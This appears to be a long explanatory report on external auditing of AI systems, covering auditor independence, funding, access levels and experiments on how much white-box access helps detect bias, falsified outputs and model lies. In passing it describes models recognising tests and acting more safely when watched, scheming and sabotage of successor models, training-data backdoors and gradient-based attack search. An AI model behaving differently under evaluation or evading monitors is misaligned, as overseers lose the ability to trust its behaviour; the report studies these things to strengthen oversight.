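There are still arguments for the partnership. Accenture can hire and organise people on a far larger scale than any nonprofit evaluator has, and Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the tests. Accenture also has a reputation to protect with its other clients. Even with a conflict of interest, an embedded evaluator may find problems that a fully independent outsider would miss.

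In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it would prefer money from a shared fund or from government, neither of which yet exists. This disclosure helps readers but does not reduce the conflict of interest. Giving the same access to evaluators with no other business at Anthropic, and letting them repeat some of Accenture's work, would be a stronger remedy. Anthropic has since given METR access, though on terms that allow redactions.

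### METR

METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments and relies on donations. Its published list of supporters includes foundations, pooled charitable funds, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

By refusing payment altogether, METR goes further than the letter requires and removes the worry that it might soften a report to keep a contract. The signatories would allow a developer to pay an evaluator as long as the money didn't depend on the findings, and SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs.

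METR's dependence on access is harder to remove. It can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and a developer that felt badly treated could refuse next time, even though METR's income wouldn't be affected. Evaluators funded by donors also depend on those donors, who have their own views about which risks matter. An evaluator whose supporters worry mainly about runaway AI may never examine a model used for hiring.

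### The auditor pledge in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor risks, set up controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the government's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

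*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in early December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. If the companies keep to this order, they will hire the auditors before the standards for the controls are due.

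In the most detailed criticism, *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the Accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

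Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which could bring business to established firms like hers. The gap she describes is still real. If the Accord doesn't define independence, nothing in it stops Anthropic from naming Accenture as its external auditor, even though that arrangement fails one of the conditions in the evaluators' letter.

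### The Gujarat experiment

All this assumes that an auditor's judgement is biased towards whoever pays. The best direct evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year field experiment in pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to obtain a yearly audit from a private firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, at random, under different rules:

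1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians went back to some of the plants soon afterwards and repeated a sample of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

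The remaining plants stayed under the old audit rules, and technicians took readings there too for comparison. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Their false readings tended to fall just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so incompetence alone can't explain the earlier false reports. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

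The experiment supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. It can't show how much either change would achieve alone, because the researchers introduced both at the same time as the repeat measurements. An AI developer that paid into a central fund but still chose its evaluator would be adopting only part of the reform.

AI auditing also lacks several features of the Gujarat system. An emission limit is a number, and a second technician can measure the same chimney a few days later. Some AI tests can also be repeated. If the hiring firm keeps an exact copy of the audited model, another auditor can resubmit a random tenth of the paired applications and compare the scores. But nobody can repeat a judgement about a company's safety culture in this way.

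Gujarat also had enough qualified firms to assign at random, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Auditors in Gujarat had a right to enter the plants. Their reports went to a regulator that could punish heavy polluters, which probably explains why plants cleaned up once the readings became accurate. If no one acts on AI audits, the same reform might make reports more accurate without changing companies' conduct much.

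### Competence and the shortage of auditors

Auditors need to understand the system as much as they need to be independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Otherwise, he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, "that role can't be audited".

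An audit team for the hiring model might include a machine-learning engineer, a statistician, and people who know recruitment and employment law. Auditing a frontier model takes many more specialists, including virologists and people who can break into computer networks. Developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more.

Putting auditors inside a company helps them learn how it works, but may make them less detached. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and end up friends with the people they should criticise. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". None of the financial conditions would prevent this. Rotating the auditors might help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

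The tester's identity can also affect how a model behaves. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models responded differently to the same tasks when its researchers changed the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. An evaluator who works through a company account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets. Running some of the same tests through an ordinary customer's account would be an easy way to check for this.

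The wider field has long lacked agreed methods. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised methodology and 1% thought existing regulation sufficient, according to a survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini that Wright (2022) summarises in *Who Audits the Auditors?* Most of the auditors did not publish their findings. These figures are several years old, but Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model.

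The survey recommended accreditation, which would put a check on the auditors themselves. An accreditation body examines whether an auditing organisation is competent and impartial, watches some of its work, and can withdraw its approval. Management auditing already has a basis for this. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. An accredited certifier should know how to check a company's risk procedures, but accreditation doesn't show that it can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

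Desai similarly argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, and that experience in one area doesn't automatically qualify anyone for the other. She cites a joint offering by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

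Outside auditors can also save effort by building on a company's own checks. In a submission published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposes three internal stages. The team that owns the system tests it, a separate function challenges those tests, and internal audit examines whether the overall process works. Qualified outsiders then review the cases that warrant it. This approach works only if the outsiders repeat enough of the internal tests to know whether they can trust the rest.

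Accreditation could do harm if it came too early or covered too much. Large firms used to paperwork would find it easiest to obtain, and few journalists or academics would apply. Some American proposals would create "independent verification organisations" to certify AI models against specific claims or requirements. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. This might happen if, for example, a certificate from an accredited body shielded the company from lawsuits. A sensible compromise would be to require accreditation only for audits with legal consequences.

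### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay its auditor. The company that creates the risk then bears the cost, and auditing can expand as fast as the industry. But this is the system that failed in Gujarat. Long contracts that the client can't end early would reduce the pressure on auditors to please the client, and so would having someone else choose the auditor. Developers will probably keep paying for most audits in the near future, so these protections deserve as much attention as the alternatives to developer payment.

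Donations have funded much of the independent work so far. According to a plan published by Tech Policy Press, donations are unpredictable and insufficient, and frontier companies should pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. For example, with a levy of 0.1% of revenue, a developer with sales of $10 billion would contribute $10 million. The fund would hire the evaluators, so a company that received a bad report could not cancel their contract.

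The plan would start with the Frontier Model Forum, which could convene its members and provide the fund's first money. But the Forum is the developers' association, and if it also chose the auditors, the companies would be selecting their auditors collectively instead of individually. Trustees with no ties to the developers would have to assign the auditors. Contributions would also need to be compulsory, or an unhappy company could stop paying.

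Insurers have a different incentive. An insurer that has promised to cover $10 million of claims against the hiring firm loses money if a lenient auditor misses a serious fault, so it has good reason to pay for a careful audit and to charge more when the results are poor. But this incentive covers only harms that lead to claims, and most applicants whom the model wrongly rejects will never find out. Some disasters would also be too large for any insurer to cover, and an insurer competing for customers may be tempted to treat them leniently.

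Publicly funded auditors don't depend on developers for money, and a government can give them legal powers to enter and inspect. Government institutes may also have access to secret information about weapons that no private evaluator could obtain. But they depend on politics. The network of government institutes that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name as it refocused on the science of evaluation. Governments also deploy AI systems. When a city scores welfare applicants, as Amsterdam did, a publicly funded auditor is independent only if the department running the system can't set the auditor's budget or dismiss its staff.

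## Levels of access and what each can show

An auditor can only judge what the developer or deployer lets it examine. For a closed model, access can range from an ordinary customer account to working on site with the people who trained it. Deeper access makes more methods possible, but some audit questions can be answered with very little access.

### Inputs and outputs

Black-box access to a hiring model is enough to measure how it treats a known population, for example by swapping the names on CVs. The same tests work on a neural network or a simple points system, because the auditor doesn't need to know what is inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited.

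The paper also treats black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the auditor gets the same configuration as customers and the model behaves the same way when it is being tested, and an auditor can't safely assume either.

The main weakness of black-box testing is that it can miss rare failures. Suppose someone slipped examples into the training data that taught the hiring model to give 95 points to any CV containing a particular six-word phrase. Engineers call this a backdoor. Ordinary CVs don't contain the phrase, so an auditor could test the model on a million of them without finding the backdoor. Causes are also hard to find, since the auditor may discover which words lower a score but not why.

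### Output probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Suppose the hiring firm asks a model whether to invite an applicant, and the probability of "yes" is 48% under a man's name and 44% under a woman's. If the model always gives the more likely answer, an auditor who sees only the answers will get "no" for both names, however many times they repeat the question. If the model picks answers at random according to these probabilities, that auditor needs about 1,200 answers per name to measure the four-point gap with a margin of error of four points. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs one query per name.

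Access to a model's output probabilities doesn't reduce the sampling an auditor needs as much when the model writes a page of reasoning before it answers. The final probability then depends on what the model happened to write, so the auditor still has to sample many times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can also use probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which gives developers a reason to withhold the probabilities.

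### Activations, gradients and fine-tuning

An auditor with access to a model's activations can examine what the model represents internally. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that the auditor trains to predict some fact about the input from the activations alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to flatter a user's politics. If a probe could not predict from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than a set of harmless sample conversations. It would not be proof, since a better probe might succeed.

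A successful probe is harder to interpret. A probe of the hiring model would probably detect gender, because CVs include names, but the model might not use that information in its score. To find out, the auditor has to alter the relevant activations and see whether the score changes.

A gradient indicates how much the output would change if each number going into the model changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. There are about 10^94 ways to fill 20 positions from a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word parts, far too many to try. The auditor instead uses gradients to pick the substitutions most likely to move the output toward a failure, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The search often produces gibberish that a human tester would not think to try.

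Fine-tuning means training the model a little further. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and if a few extra examples bring out the answer, the knowledge was probably already there. If it takes thousands of examples, the auditor may have taught the model something new. Testing with fine-tuning matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or whose weights the developer plans to publish, because outsiders could do the same.

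### Data, documents, logs and staff

Auditors with access to training data can find problems that no test question would reveal. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use the developer's documents to decide what to test first. If the developer's own test reports cover English thoroughly but Spanish hardly at all, the auditor can start with Spanish.

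Logs record what happened, and staff can explain why. Suppose the hiring firm's policy requires a bias check before each release. The policy document proves only that the rule exists. The release log might show that version 3 was released two days before its bias check, and an engineer might explain that this happens whenever a big customer is waiting.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer use its infrastructure, staff and documents together, with the same access as the company's own risk-assessment team or the team responsible for the system. It also cites a method that needs fewer resources, in which METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their answers included information missing from their public documents, but the evaluator still has to check the companies' own statements.

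An auditor with every document and no model has a similar problem, because it must take the developer's test results on trust.

### What the box labels leave out

The labels for access levels are inconsistent. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class most of it as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not to the model's internals. Readers of an audit report that lists only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell what the auditor saw.

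Several other conditions can matter as much as the label:

- **Versions without safeguards.** When a public model refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell what it would have answered. A "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse, gives a better idea of the worst case. The auditor also needs the public version, to learn how hard the safeguards are to get past.
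- **Visible reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text can help an auditor distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is holding back.
- **Query limits.** At 1,000 queries a day, the three million clean tests needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would take more than eight years.
- **Time.** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access has a cost too, since the developer may have to delay the release, or may change the model while the evaluators are still testing it.
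- **Technical help.** Developers can spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work. An auditor who receives the weights without the code and settings may have to repeat that effort.

Visible reasoning has become less reliable as models have learned to recognise tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the model's reasoning that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary black-box tester can't edit a model's reasoning this way. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, internal signs of recognition appeared in 6.5% of cases and written signs in 0.8%.

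Auditors who can access only the public product also cannot see what companies do with their models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could try to sabotage its successor long before its own release, so tests of the finished version would come too late. Those tests also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model that its staff use. GovAI, the research centre that published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, therefore wants evaluators to examine internal monitoring, security controls and permissions as well as the model.

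### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

The current debate over access largely follows a paper that Casper and colleagues published in January 2024. As far as the public knew then, outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021 Google had told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output testing.

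Casper and colleagues first argue that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss backdoors and unusual attacks. This is a good argument about rare failures, but it has little relevance to audits that measure averages. An auditor can estimate women's selection rate from a fair sample of applicants without seeing the model's weights. White-box methods such as gradient search can also miss failures, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse the inner workings of large models thoroughly.

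They next object that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately. An auditor who sees a harmless answer can't tell whether the model behaved well or a filter blocked a harmful answer. But the developer could let the auditor switch off the filters without sharing the model's weights, so the objection supports better black-box access as much as it supports white-box access.

Another objection is that the results depend on the questions the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass. Auditors can partly prevent such training by keeping some tests private, as SecureBio does. But the objection has become stronger since 2024, because a model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better even if nobody has leaked the tests.

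Casper and colleagues also distrust black-box explanations. A language model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant may have little to do with how it reached that decision. Methods that examine the model's internals can also mislead, but they let the auditor change a suspected cause and watch the effect. They add that knowing the cause helps the developer repair the fault. That is useful, but an auditor can correctly fail a system without knowing how to fix it.

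Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an open model, then trying the same text on the closed ones. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that a black-box auditor can get some of their benefit by developing attacks on an open model first.

The paper's title is therefore too sweeping for an audit of hiring outcomes. It is much closer to the truth when a developer wants an auditor to confirm that a model will not do something dangerous. The paper's conclusion is more measured than its title. It recommends that auditors disclose their access and that access increase with the level of scrutiny required, and it acknowledges that deep access doesn't guarantee a rigorous audit.

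### The developers' reply

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' view that access should fit the purpose of the assessment. An outsider confirming a company's results may need the test documents and a nearly identical model to rerun the tests. One applying independent methods usually needs more time with the model, and perhaps a version with limited safety training. In both cases, the Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and weights.

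It is often sensible to give reviewers the test materials without the model's weights. For example, to judge whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology, a reviewer needs the quiz and its scoring rules, and the weights would add nothing.

The developer usually defines the audit's purpose and decides the minimum access it requires, but an auditor often learns what it needs only after it has started looking. In Amsterdam, fairness results for gender and nationality would have been the minimum needed to check the city's own analysis, but they would not have revealed Smart Check's bias against full-time parents.

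Apollo Research proposes instead that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's internal evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator and would benefit from this rule. Still, the rule allows access to be tailored to an audit's purpose, and it makes the developer justify each restriction. It would be less useful at a company whose own evaluators had examined very little.

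The promise of "employee-level" access is just as open to interpretation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of that promise.

### Access levels under the EU Code of Practice

Two groups of researchers published schemes in January 2026 to make such promises more precise. Charnock, Casper and colleagues address the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They match an access level to each of three phrases in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

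**Access Level 1** is the paper's interpretation of best practice and of the minimum under the Code. Before release, evaluators can query the model, versions from earlier in its training and a helpful-only version. They can see the raw reasoning and switch off the filters. They are also told the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which dangerous subjects the training data covered, how the safeguards work and, in outline, what the company's own tests found. They get at least 20 business days. According to the paper, this level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

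**Access Level 2**, the state of the art, adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and a detailed account of the company's test methods. It might suit a model much more capable than the last one. The paper describes it as "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

**Access Level 3** goes beyond existing practice. It adds activations, gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, and gives evaluators more than 20 business days to use them. The authors suggest it for cases such as when a release decision depends on the evaluation. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

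Charnock and colleagues inferred the levels partly from what companies had already done, so companies that give little access can help to keep "best practice" low. They accept that people can disagree about what the Code requires, and a stricter reading is possible. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients and the raw scores behind output probabilities among the Code's examples of adequate access for outside evaluators, and Level 1 includes none of them. The Institute also notes that a developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one already proven safe, or if the developer can't find any after reasonable efforts.

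### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies in the company as a whole. The levels specify the access, time and methods behind the auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, raw reasoning, filters on or off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
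| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware |
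| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Determined deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly.

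The higher levels are meant to catch problems that an auditor could miss even with full access to one model. An auditor might examine a company's best-behaved product while a riskier model runs internally. The company might change a filter after the audit. Parts that are safe separately might be dangerous together, such as when a harmless chatbot gains the ability to run programs. The servers that hold the model's weights might be insecure even if the public product is secure, so a thief could take the model and run it without safeguards.

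An evaluator could therefore have Access Level 3 for a model and still fall short of AAL-2 for the company if it could not interview staff or inspect decision records.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that companies have promised to open their operations. Access gives an auditor an opportunity to collect evidence but does not guarantee that the auditor will use it well. An evaluator with full white-box access for a week may have time only for the tests it could have run through a customer account. An evaluator who reads 300 documents chosen by the company sees only what the company wanted to share.

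Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claim and try to verify or falsify it. Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. Having a staff badge and laptop wouldn't be enough to verify this, but the evaluator could take a list of all the agents that ran last month, draw 200 at random and look for each one in the monitoring records. Any missing agent would disprove the claim. If none is missing, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the monitoring missed fewer than about 1.5% of the agents on the list.

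The evaluator must then check that the list is complete, perhaps against records of computing use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest sampling logs at random and giving whistleblowers protected channels to guard against selective disclosure. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

### Matching access to the question

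Auditors need the most access when checking a model for hidden goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model's willingness to subvert its makers: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the developer would notice subversive reasoning. An auditor would need training records, versions of the model to test, logs of internal use, the model's raw reasoning, and the systems that monitor that reasoning to check these claims. Apollo also wants access to activations, in case the model conceals its reasoning. Even then, an auditor could find strong evidence of a hidden goal more easily than rule one out.

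After an incident, the evidence may be spread among several organisations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents the assistant used, so it can find out whether someone planted a false document. Only the model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator that sees only the outputs has to experiment on a substitute model, and its conclusions will be much weaker. Investigators also need to act quickly, because the text the assistant was processing may vanish within moments and the developer may update the model without notice.

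The table gives the least access that could answer each question, though a particular case may need more.

| Audit question | Least access needed | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hiring arrangement disadvantage women? | The employer's records of applicants and invitations; black-box access as well, to isolate the effect of a name | Why the model scores women lower |
| Has the model leaked personal data? | Black-box access, plus a trustworthy record to compare with the output | Whose other data the model could reveal; a search of the training data would narrow this down |
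| Does the model have a hidden goal? | Raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tuning, activations, training records and logs of internal use | Whether the model has a goal that current methods can't detect |
| Is a safety claim false? | For a claimed refusal rate, black-box access; for a claim about past tests, the test records; for a claim about internal monitoring, the logs and staff | Whether the claim fails outside the sample |
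| What caused an incident? | The deployer's logs, prompts and consulted documents from that time; the developer's training records and model internals if those don't explain it | Anything that depended on evidence nobody saved |

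## Experiments that measure what access is worth

Researchers can measure how much worse an audit is without deeper access. They take a model they know everything about, show a simulated auditor only part of it, and check how often the auditor is right. Goyal and colleagues did this for three audit tasks in November 2026. They varied access to the model's internals as well as two things most arguments about access ignore, the number of queries and the auditor's computing capacity. Other groups have planted flaws in language models and compared tools auditors might use to find them.

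### A simulated auditor

Goyal and colleagues use a small neural network, called a "probe", as the auditor in their experiments. It receives whatever information the auditor is given access to and returns a verdict. They train the probe on cases with known answers, then score it on new cases.

The lowest level of access is the model's final answer. The next level adds the numbers behind the answer, such as word probabilities. Each further level adds one of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe, measured in parameters (weights). The researchers tested every combination of access, data and compute 64 times, with different random choices each time.

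For verdicts such as "honest" or "lie", the probe's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The results form level curves, each of which joins combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. If 100 queries with deep access lie on the same curve as 1,000 queries with shallow access, the deeper access is worth 900 extra queries. Where extra access never improves the audit, it is worth nothing for that task.

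A better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds.

### Fairness gaps

For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each classifier took five numbers, one of which marked a person's group, and output yes or no. The training rewarded some classifiers for treating the two groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap between groups varied widely across classifiers. The auditor sent between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and estimated the difference between the groups' average outputs.

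For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

This is to be expected, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and seeing the activations doesn't make the sample larger. With only 50 people per group, the margin of error in the hiring example would be about 19 percentage points.

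A real hiring model is far more complicated than these classifiers, but the argument about averages doesn't depend on a model's size. The finding about compute is less likely to carry over. The researchers had to train the probe on more than 1,000 other classifiers whose gaps they knew, while a human auditor can calculate the gap directly with almost no computing power.

### Falsified answers

Counting outputs works only if the outputs are genuine. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes ran the model on a different input and passed off the result as the answer to the auditor's query. In the hiring example, the auditor would submit one woman's CV and receive the higher score of a similar CV.

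The researchers built 1,500 more small classifiers for this task. To make the fraud hard to spot, they replaced each query with a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, whatever the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a plain "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. Averaged across all data and compute settings, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers have lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

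Full access made detection possible but far from certain, since those gains bring the average to only about 0.69. That average, however, includes audits with a single query.

The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the confidence, they tended to get borderline cases with raw scores near zero. An auditor who could see the raw score caught almost all of these substitutes without access to any hidden layers.

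Even the careful simulated developer was caught, because the genuine activations it handed over came from the wrong input. A real cheat might avoid that mistake. Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing several layers of consistent activations would be harder than changing an answer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. An auditor might also catch a false answer without any internal access by sending the same CV through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the scores, but their simulated auditor had no second source.

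### Lies by language models

The third task used four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. A user asked the model whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. If the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly, the answer counted as a lie if the model normally got that statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

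The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes. "No hidden layers" means the auditor saw the reply and a summary of its word probabilities. "One hidden layer" adds the layer nearest the output.

| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 1,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.883 | 0.961 |
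| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.843 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.981 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a higher score (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without one (0.90), and 3,000 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98. Without the word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.86.

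The number of extra transcripts needed to make up for the missing hidden layer differs greatly between models. It was about 900 for Mistral and about 2,900 for Gemma, while even 3,000 weren't enough for Llama and Qwen. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Mistral would therefore require too little access to Qwen.

Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor saw, which added 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

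The auditor without access to hidden layers was at a disadvantage because its probe received only a compressed count of the words in each reply and had no outside facts to check the reply against. A real auditor could look up Bishkek in an encyclopedia and mark the reply as false without any access to the model. Internal access is more valuable when the auditor can't check the answer independently, such as when a model says it doesn't know how to do something.

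A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can also leave an auditor with many false alarms to check. Suppose a detector of roughly that quality catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies.

### New kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lies. In one set, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denied knowing it. In another, the model gave a different answer to a multiple-choice question than it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, the model falsely described its own character.

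With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. The multiple-choice lies were the hardest to detect. Probes with full access to Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on them, no better than guessing. With only the replies and word probabilities, they scored 0.57 and 0.56, so extra access made these audits slightly worse. Extra transcripts of the familiar lies also lowered the average score on new lies by about 0.02 to 0.03 whenever the probe had access to hidden layers.

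The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. A probe that detects the instruction will miss a lie told without one. The Llama results fit this explanation, since the score fell least for the false self-descriptions, where the model can also be instructed to lie.

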